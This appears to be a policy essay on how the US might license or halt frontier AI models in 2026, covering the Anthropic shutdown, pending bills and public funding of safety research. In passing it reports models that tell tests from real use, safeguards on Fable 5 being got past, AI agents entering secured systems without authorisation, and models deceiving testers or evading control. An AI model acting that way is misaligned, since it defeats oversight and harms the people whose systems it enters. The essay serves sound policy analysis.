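The European Commission can request that a developer withdraw a model, and Chinese officials check chatbots before the public can use them. No American statute gives officials either power over frontier AI, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an unpublished letter to take two of the world's most capable models off the market. Much of the debate in Washington is now about who should be able to stop a model and what they should have to prove first.

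### How a licence works

Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023. Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the first full account of how licensing might work for frontier models. They thought these models would be hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm, and copies spread quickly once somebody publishes or steals the weights. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report so that officials could see what companies were doing, and some way of enforcing the standards. Licensing was the strictest enforcement method they considered.

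A licensing system for frontier AI would have four steps:

1. A company needs a licence if it plans to do something above a set threshold, such as training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Officials can check computing power before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger.
2. The company presents its evidence. Anderljung and colleagues wanted it to assess the model's dangerous abilities and how well people could control it, let outsiders examine it, and choose precautions to match the results.
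3. The regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. If serious doubt remains, the company cannot go ahead.
4. After approval, the company keeps monitoring the model and reports new dangers. The regulator can add conditions or withdraw the licence.

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that its plan is safe enough. In other kinds of regulation, the government usually has to show that something is wrong before it can intervene.

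Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes how the government could require separate licences for a data centre, a training run and a release. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Licensing only the release would be simpler, but the licence would come too late if someone stole the model during training. It would also have done nothing about the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's internal tests.

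### Whether regulators have a test that predicts safety

Drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors all need official approval in the United States, but the evidence behind that approval differs a great deal.

Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the maker normally has to show in controlled trials that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The trials use people much like those who will later take the drug, so the results are a fairly direct forecast of its effects. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Trials can still miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

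The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs partly through physical tests. A wing, for example, must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. When engineers can't test a failure physically, they calculate its odds from the known reliability of parts, and aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. This method failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly if its new flight software activated when it shouldn't, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's employees.

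The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies more on calculation because a meltdown cannot be tested on a working reactor. Engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply might fail, then work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. These estimates are uncertain, but the physics is well understood, and a reactor does not behave differently during an inspection.

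Regulators have nothing as good for frontier AI. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a protected network. It is much harder to show that a model lacks one or that its safeguards will hold, because testers may not have found the right prompt. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Smith described the science of evaluation as in its infancy, with leading developers still finding problems after release.

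Licensing can still be justified when the tests are poor, but the regulator will often make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that the regulator's tests identify 8 of them but also flag one in ten of the safe models. The regulator would then refuse 107 models, 99 of them safe, and would license two dangerous ones. These refusals would be worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model did more than about 12 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, which is plausible if the dangerous model could cause a catastrophe. However, the public might wrongly take a licence as proof of safety.

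### What the executive branch did in 2026

Within hours of taking office in 2025, President Trump cancelled a Biden order that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). The White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. The following month Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared a possible clearance system for new models with the FDA's review of drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

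The order that Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It covered the government's own cyber defences, criminal misuse of AI, and a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model (Mintz, *AI Washington Report*, 2026). A group led by the National Security Agency would design the framework, under which developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026).

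The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI". It also points out that the order creates a government benchmark for judging when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a licensing system would need.

The government already had a unit that could do some of this testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to stop a release. It tests for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models that anyone can download. In May 2026 CAISI judged that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

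#### The shutdown of Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

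The department acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported the company in an open letter. An anonymous White House official described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. The government gave no official explanation. On 18 June, House members from both parties demanded one and asked whether other companies should expect similar treatment, as Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post.

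A second letter on 26 June made an exception for certain trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

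#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general release but limited it at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

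### Licensing without a licensing law

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single step created it. He writes that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. He regards the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers. Some critics on the right agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as setting up an involuntary approval system under a voluntary name.

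Companies waited for approval, and the government attached conditions. But outsiders do not know what triggers a review or what evidence a developer must present. The administration finished the framework in August without publishing it. The questions still open in October included which models the framework covers and who has access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026).

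No law required OpenAI to limit its release, but it had just seen its main rival lose its best products overnight. The government has therefore gained much of a licensing authority's power without the published rules, deadlines and appeals that would normally limit it.

Export controls were also a poor fit. They usually restrict a defined use, such as developing a weapon. The Atlantic Council criticises the department for suspending a whole service instead. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret. Export rules for encryption worked similarly, with published limits on key length.

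### Who could stop a model under the main proposals

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | July 2026 | Reported in October 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who can stop a model | The Energy Department tests models but cannot reject them | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Congress imposes a pause, then a new agency reviews models |
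| What they must find | That the developer has not joined the testing programme or has withheld information | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | Nothing for the pause; superintelligence for the permanent ban |
| Position in December 2026 | Before the Senate Commerce Committee | Before House committees | Private draft | Introduced in both houses |

#### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

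In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing advanced models. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is less demanding. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day.

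The department would report the risks to the developer, but the developer could release the model even if it did badly in the tests. The programme would mainly gather evidence for later rules. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would not make developers wait for permission. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

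- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations reports serious incidents and publishes information about new models.
- A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI and had revenue above $50 million over three years follows a published safety framework and hires an outside auditor each year.
- A developer with at least $10 billion of such spending and revenue above $5 billion also submits to continuing assessment by an auditor that the Commerce Department has licensed.

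Unlike the state laws, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, sets a level of safety. A licensed auditor judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model can meet this standard without taking every worthwhile precaution. In the running example, a $60 million precaution is worth taking because it would cut expected harm from $100 million to $20 million, but a model with $500 million of benefits would meet the standard without it.

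The auditor could lose its licence if it approved models that failed the standard. But it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of being sued by victims would give it little reason to be careful.

If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on new evidence.

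A court could review the case only after the final order, except for constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose 45 days before a judge considered whether the danger was real. Anthropic's 19-day shutdown would have ended before then. But Anthropic would have received a stated reason and a chance at a hearing, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one Anthropic received would be unenforceable if it was based substantially on such a risk. The government might still use export controls for other reasons, such as denying technology to a foreign army.

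The bill sets a high threshold for using the emergency power, with the same minimum levels of casualties and property damage as the state laws. The Hugging Face breach caused far less harm than that, so officials might have struggled to justify an order even after learning of it. Civil penalties for disobeying an order could reach $10 million a day, about 5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. Prison terms of up to 10 years for wilful violations would probably matter more to executives.

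#### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico revealed that Anthropic had shown lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. Its thresholds for deaths and damage match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

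Outside evaluators would register with the department. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has just been through a shutdown, so it has an obvious interest in making them harder. Requiring a judge's approval would not have to cause a long delay, because American courts can issue temporary orders within hours. But the judge would have to assess technical evidence that quickly, and might hesitate to stop a product worth billions of dollars because of a disputed test.

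#### The Sanders-Casar bill

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose pausing advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. They would also permanently ban superintelligence. People who broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

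Their summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of subjects. Some existing models might qualify, depending on how the agency measured this. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria in the bill, such as entering secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents did in July. The permanent ban could therefore apply much sooner than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

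### Prospects in the new Congress

All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The FRONTIER Act has advanced little since July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It may lose some Democratic votes because it would displace state laws on frontier AI disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

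The new Democratic majorities could pass a bill in the House, but they would need a few Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, an override would take at least 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues also report that Democrats disagree over whether to create a special House panel on AI, which some incoming committee leaders oppose because it would reduce their authority.

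Other proposals will compete for attention. According to WLRN, the AI Kill Switch Act, from a Democrat and a Republican, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. Without it, an emergency order would be of little use. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, joins the House in January and wants federal safety standards that independent bodies verify.

### Regulatory capture

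Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual outcome, because companies with much at stake lobby harder than members of the public who each have little to gain. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to the American airline market from 1938 to 1978 and admitted no new major airline. Frontier AI has similar conditions, with a few very rich companies and officials who may hope to work for them later.

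Supporters of regulation can reply that self-regulation gives companies even more control over the rules. They can also design a regulator to make favouritism more visible. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to publish its final orders, state attorneys general could enforce many of the duties, and a congressional watchdog would report each year on the auditors' independence. These provisions would not help much if a Commerce Secretary friendly to the industry never issued an order.

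### Scarce expertise

Smith observes that most people who understand machine learning work in companies and universities. A regulator without enough of them may rely on the developer's own analysis, as the FAA did with Boeing. Licensing would make the problem worse, because officials would have to judge every model above the threshold rather than only those that caused alarm.

The government could use outside auditors, the national laboratories and CAISI to fill part of the gap. CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models show that federal staff can already measure some abilities. But auditors would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the regulator. More staff would help a regulator apply the available methods, but improving those methods would require research.

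### Slow decisions

The FDA normally aims to review a standard new drug application in about 10 months, and an AI model could be out of date by then. Rules can become outdated just as quickly. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its first regulations, and Anthropic revised its own safety policy several times over a similar period in 2026.

Congress could set a short deadline after which approval became automatic, but an overworked regulator would then let through models it had not examined. An emergency power to stop a model avoids this problem because developers can release models without waiting for approval, but it works only if officials notice a danger in time. The Hugging Face breach unfolded within days, so a regulator that waited for an auditor's report might act only after the damage was done.

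### Barriers to entry

A licence might cost a start-up almost as much as it costs Google, and Smith warns that complicated rules could entrench a few powerful companies. Established developers therefore have a selfish reason to support licensing. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is open to this objection because it applies to anyone above the computing threshold, whatever their revenue.

The FRONTIER Act largely answers the concern about small companies by reserving the most expensive duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. But the Commerce Department could only raise the thresholds, not lower them. If better methods let a small company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

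A licence that required developers to be able to withdraw their models would in effect prohibit open-weight release. Courts may also treat publishing weights as speech, and they are especially suspicious of laws that require the government's permission to speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether publishing weights is speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

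### Political misuse

A president who can stop a model could use that power against an unfriendly company or for partisan gain. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one party's national committee, but not the other's, early access to a new model before an election. It also notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it used export controls to restrict the company's models. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. This does not prove that the export controls were retaliation, but secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

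In June the government stopped a model without a statute, which also weakens this objection to having one. A law could require officials to give reasons, notify Congress and defend their decision in court. Anthropic's draft would protect companies better than the FRONTIER Act, which leaves the decision to a cabinet member and lets a court overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Neither would prevent the opposite abuse, in which a president protects a favoured company by refusing to act.

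### The race with China

RANE warns that restricting the release and export of American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing ones. In mid-2026 Chinese models already handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to National Law Review. President Emmanuel Macron of France told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in June that an American "switch" would damage the companies themselves.

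This objection is stronger the longer a regulator holds up development. In July CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. A 19-day shutdown is about a tenth of that lead, whereas a 10-month review would exceed it. Delaying a release also sets a company back less than stopping development, since the company can keep working on its next model. The Sanders-Casar pause would stop development for an unknown period, so the objection applies to it much more strongly. Its sponsors want international agreements and export controls to restrain other countries, but China has not agreed to a pause.

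Some regulation could help preserve the American lead. Smith points out that a rival country could steal a model from a data centre with weak security, and a licence could require better protection. But an American regulator would have little control over foreign open-weight models. Stopping the most capable American model may therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, though a delay of a few months could give defenders time to fix vulnerable software.

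### A new agency or a unit inside Commerce

The Commerce Department already has CAISI's testers, officials who run export controls, and relationships with the developers. The FRONTIER Act proposes an under secretary there, who could begin work sooner than an agency that had to hire everyone. Smith considers the Energy Department another candidate because its laboratories have powerful computers and experience with nuclear secrets.

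The Commerce Department also promotes American business, which could conflict with stopping a valuable American product. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and licensed reactors, which was part of why Congress divided it in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened about three months after the law passed because it inherited the old commission's regulatory staff. Congress could similarly build a new AI agency around CAISI.

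A separate agency would not automatically be independent of the president. The president could normally dismiss the head of the cabinet-level agency that Sanders and Casar propose, as with the Commerce Secretary. A commission whose members serve fixed terms might offer more protection, but Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025.

The White House told Congress in March 2026 not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that by July it was considering an independent organisation modelled on FINRA, which regulates brokers. Such a body could pay higher salaries than the civil service, but it would need statutory authority to force a developer to stop.

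## Public funding of safety research

Agencies, auditors and courts that have to judge frontier models need better ways to tell safe models from dangerous ones. Developers could afford the research needed to find them, but only some of it would earn them money, and governments have so far spent little on the rest.

### Why companies may spend too little

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reliable way to detect when a model deceives its testers would cost $100 million to develop. It would save each of four companies $30 million in accidents and repairs, or $120 million in total. A company that paid for it alone would lose $70 million. Even if three companies shared the cost, each would pay about $33 million to save $30 million.

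If all four companies split the cost equally, each pays $25 million and comes out $5 million ahead. But one company could offer only $11 million, leaving the others to pay just under $30 million each, which is still slightly better for them than having no method. If two companies try this, the other two would have to pay $39 million each, and the deal would fail.

The companies' savings also exclude the benefits to everyone else. Suppose the method would prevent another $200 million of harm to outsiders who could never recover damages. It would then be worth developing even at a cost of $250 million, but the four companies together would pay no more than $120 million. A joint research venture or the mutual insurer that Trout proposes could help them share costs, but neither would make them pay for benefits to outsiders. Wider liability would shift some of the $200 million onto the companies,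 and public money could fund research to prevent the harm that liability doesn't cover.

Companies have good reason to fund research that makes their products more reliable. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The technique helps a model refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model follow ordinary instructions, which customers pay for. Developers have refined it extensively, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes, and they need no subsidy to continue.

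In the same article, Trout expects the shortage to be worst in exploratory research, such as attempts to build AI systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour. That work could take years and fail, and rivals could copy it if it succeeded. Even an insurer covering the whole industry would be unlikely to fund a new way of building AI that was unrelated to its customers' existing products. Trout therefore considers public grants essential.

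Some research could also hurt the company that paid for it. An independent test might show that a model is dangerous, delay its release and give victims' lawyers evidence. A developer has little reason to look hard for signs that its chatbot makes lonely users lonelier. Tools for regulators, such as a way to confirm how much computing power a company used in training, have few commercial buyers.

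### Who pays now

Britain has one of the largest public programmes. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, does research and gives grants to other researchers. DSIT (2025), the government's science and technology department, budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the annual budget to £100 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the government also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

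The United States has most of the leading developers but spends much less on its equivalent, CAISI. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Up to $10 million of this was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years.

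Politicians of both parties want more funding for CAISI but have not agreed on an amount. The administration requested $28 million for 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the previous figure at $11 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%. In June, a House discussion draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed $300 million for CAISI over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

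The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills, and the one on CAISI included only $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0, along with nine others on research, education and standards. Its members added research on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers, and asked CAISI to assess how far AI can do AI research by itself.

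None of these bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena, and like the FRONTIER Act they will lapse in January. Even if the CAISI bill passed, it would only authorise spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. Neenan (2026) reports in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* that federal funding runs out on 11 December and that Congress may pass a stopgap. Stopgaps usually continue the previous year's spending, which would leave CAISI with about $10 million.

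| Funder | Amount | Why the figure is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, UK | £60 million a year planned from 2026/27 | Includes testing and running costs as well as research |
| CAISI, US | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Pays for testing and standards as well as research |
| National Science Foundation, US | $8.8 billion in fiscal 2026 | Covers every field the agency supports |
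| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million from the 2024 budget | Covers five years, so about C$10 million a year |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million of funding | Pays largely for carrying out the AI Act |
| Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic funder | About $40 million offered in 2025 | One call for proposals, not an annual budget |

Even the British and American institutes are hard to compare. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The official budgets suggest a wider funding gap, since the British institute's £60 million is roughly $80 million, but CAISI can also draw on the rest of NIST.

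The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, awarded $10.9 million in 2023 for research on safe machine learning. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, helped to fund the programme. Congress rejected the administration's proposal to cut the NSF's overall budget by 57% in 2026, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that federal research funding as a whole is still due to fall in 2027. The $5 billion in that headline is for using AI in science, not for making AI safe.

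Frontier developers may well spend more on safety research than all these funders, but outsiders cannot check this. American accounting rules require a listed company to report its total spending on research and development, but not the share that goes to safety. A company could also classify the same project as either safety work or product development. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. This is weak evidence about company budgets, because developers keep much of their research secret.

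### Ways to spend public money

Grants can pay for many approaches when nobody knows which will work. Britain's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In its first round, it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of up to £1 million each, according to the AI Security Institute. The average was about £450,000, enough for a small team for a year or two. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications, in fields from mathematics to cognitive science, so about one in 13 succeeded. A larger fund could probably have supported more worthwhile work, though some of the rejected applications were no doubt weak.

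A grant programme can fail because officials choose projects badly or because funding ends before a difficult project produces results. Its donors may also have their own interests. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the total, and Microsoft also gave money, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Their money lets the fund support more research, but a programme that relied on developers might avoid projects likely to embarrass them. The AI Security Institute has separately given 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI-related risks, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

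A government laboratory can keep a permanent staff, handle secret information about weapons and test models that developers would not show to a university. Its main difficulty is hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". These recruits would bring recent knowledge of the industry, but some would be testing the products of a past or future employer.

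Governments can also interfere with their own laboratories. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI four days after he started. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, although its view of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 became public the following month. It is harder for one government to silence grant-funded researchers at universities in several countries.

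Prizes cost the government little unless somebody succeeds. In February a bipartisan group of senators proposed prize competitions for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Those prizes are mainly for useful applications of AI, but the same approach could reward safety research. Prizes work best when judges can easily recognise success. Judges could check whether a new defence for a model's weights resists a team of hackers, but they would struggle to confirm that a model has no hidden goals. Researchers also have to raise money for the work before they can win. A team that spends $10 million for a one-in-four chance of winning needs a prize of more than $40 million to make the attempt worthwhile.

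Public computing power lets researchers run experiments they could not otherwise afford. The United States began a pilot scheme, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024, and one of the ten bills would make it permanent. Obernolte fears that without it, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Britain offers free computing through its AI Research Resource, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the Alignment Project has £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business. But a general-purpose scheme may do little for safety, because most applicants will want to make AI more useful. Computing power also does not give researchers access to models that developers keep private.

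### Ways to raise the money, or make companies spend it

A tax credit lowers the cost of safety research and lets companies choose which research to do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites several proposals for such credits, including Eyal and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2024). A 25% credit would not make the $100 million method worthwhile for a company paying alone, because it would still spend $75 million to save $30 million. The credit would have to exceed 70%. Smaller credits mostly reward research that a company was already close to doing, and they encourage it to relabel product development as safety work. Companies with no taxable profit, probably including OpenAI, would gain nothing immediately unless the government paid the credit in cash.

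A levy makes developers pay into a common fund. In the example, charging each of the four companies $25 million would pay for the method and leave each $5 million better off, and no company could hold out for a smaller share. The rate could be low. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would raise about $68 million a year, more than six times CAISI's current budget.

New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of running their AI laws, though not for research. American drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing. Such fees give an agency a steadier income than annual appropriations, but they can make it reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. A levy based on revenue doesn't reward caution, because it charges careful and careless developers alike. It would also miss a foreign developer that gives its model away, unless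 the law set another basis for charging it.

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. For a company that spent $10 billion a year on AI research, this would be about $3.3 billion, roughly 40 times the British institute's planned budget.

Spending on that scale could attract researchers who now work on making models more capable, and those doing the safety research would have full access to the newest systems. But the company would choose the topics, and would probably prefer those that also improve its products. To enforce a legal quota, officials would need a definition of safety research precise enough for accountants to apply, and they would still be measuring how much was spent, not what the research found.

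OpenAI adopted a voluntary quota in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI had not published the figures outsiders would have needed to check.

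### What the British institute has produced

The British institute's most immediate results are the flaws it finds in new models. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the institute's larger budget helps it find flaws, although it may also have had better access or more freedom to share its findings. The number of flaws it finds does not indicate how many remain.

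The institute's research has also addressed a problem that few companies have a commercial reason to solve. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the dangerous material. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo this refusal training with further training. A group that included researchers from the institute and the non-profit EleutherAI instead filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data (O'Brien, Casper et al., *Deep Ignorance*, 2025).

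The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of dangerous text, and their unrelated abilities did not noticeably suffer. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and the method may work less well on a much larger model, which might infer what the filter removed. The researchers published the method, giving all open-weight developers a safeguard they can add before release.

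### Objections to public funding

Public money may replace private money. If the detection method cost only $25 million, a single company would develop it to save itself $30 million, and a government that paid instead would save that company money without producing any extra research. Public funding could still help if the company would have kept the method secret, since publication would save the other three companies a total of $90 million. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research funding attracts £2 of private funding on average, but this figure covers research of all kinds and is weak evidence about AI safety. The risk is lowest for work that developers would rather not pay for. DSIT applied a similar test to another of the institute's grant programmes, giving priority to ideas "that would not be realised without this support".

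Safety research can also make AI more capable. Researchers worried about controlling AI, including Paul Christiano, now CAISI's head of AI safety, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. The technique later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, which intensified the commercial race. Interpretability research could have a similar effect if it shows engineers how to improve a model. Funders therefore have reason to choose projects carefully, though the concern applies less to tests for dangerous abilities, better security, or filtering that removes knowledge from a model. Companies will also fund much of the research that most improves capabilities, even without public money.

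Outside researchers often cannot study the most advanced models. They can examine the internals of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, but these models are several months behind the frontier. Researchers can still use them to answer many questions about how models learn or why safeguards fail, but not to find out whether the newest model can break into a hospital's network. The British institute gets early access to some models because developers agree to give it, and they could stop. More funding would not change this, but the EU's power to demand access could.

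New findings may also change little if nobody has to act on them. Transformer points out that no law requires federal officials or developers to listen to CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's order in June, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. In Britain, developers have published the institute's findings without being legally required to, but they may cooperate less when a fix is expensive or would delay a release.

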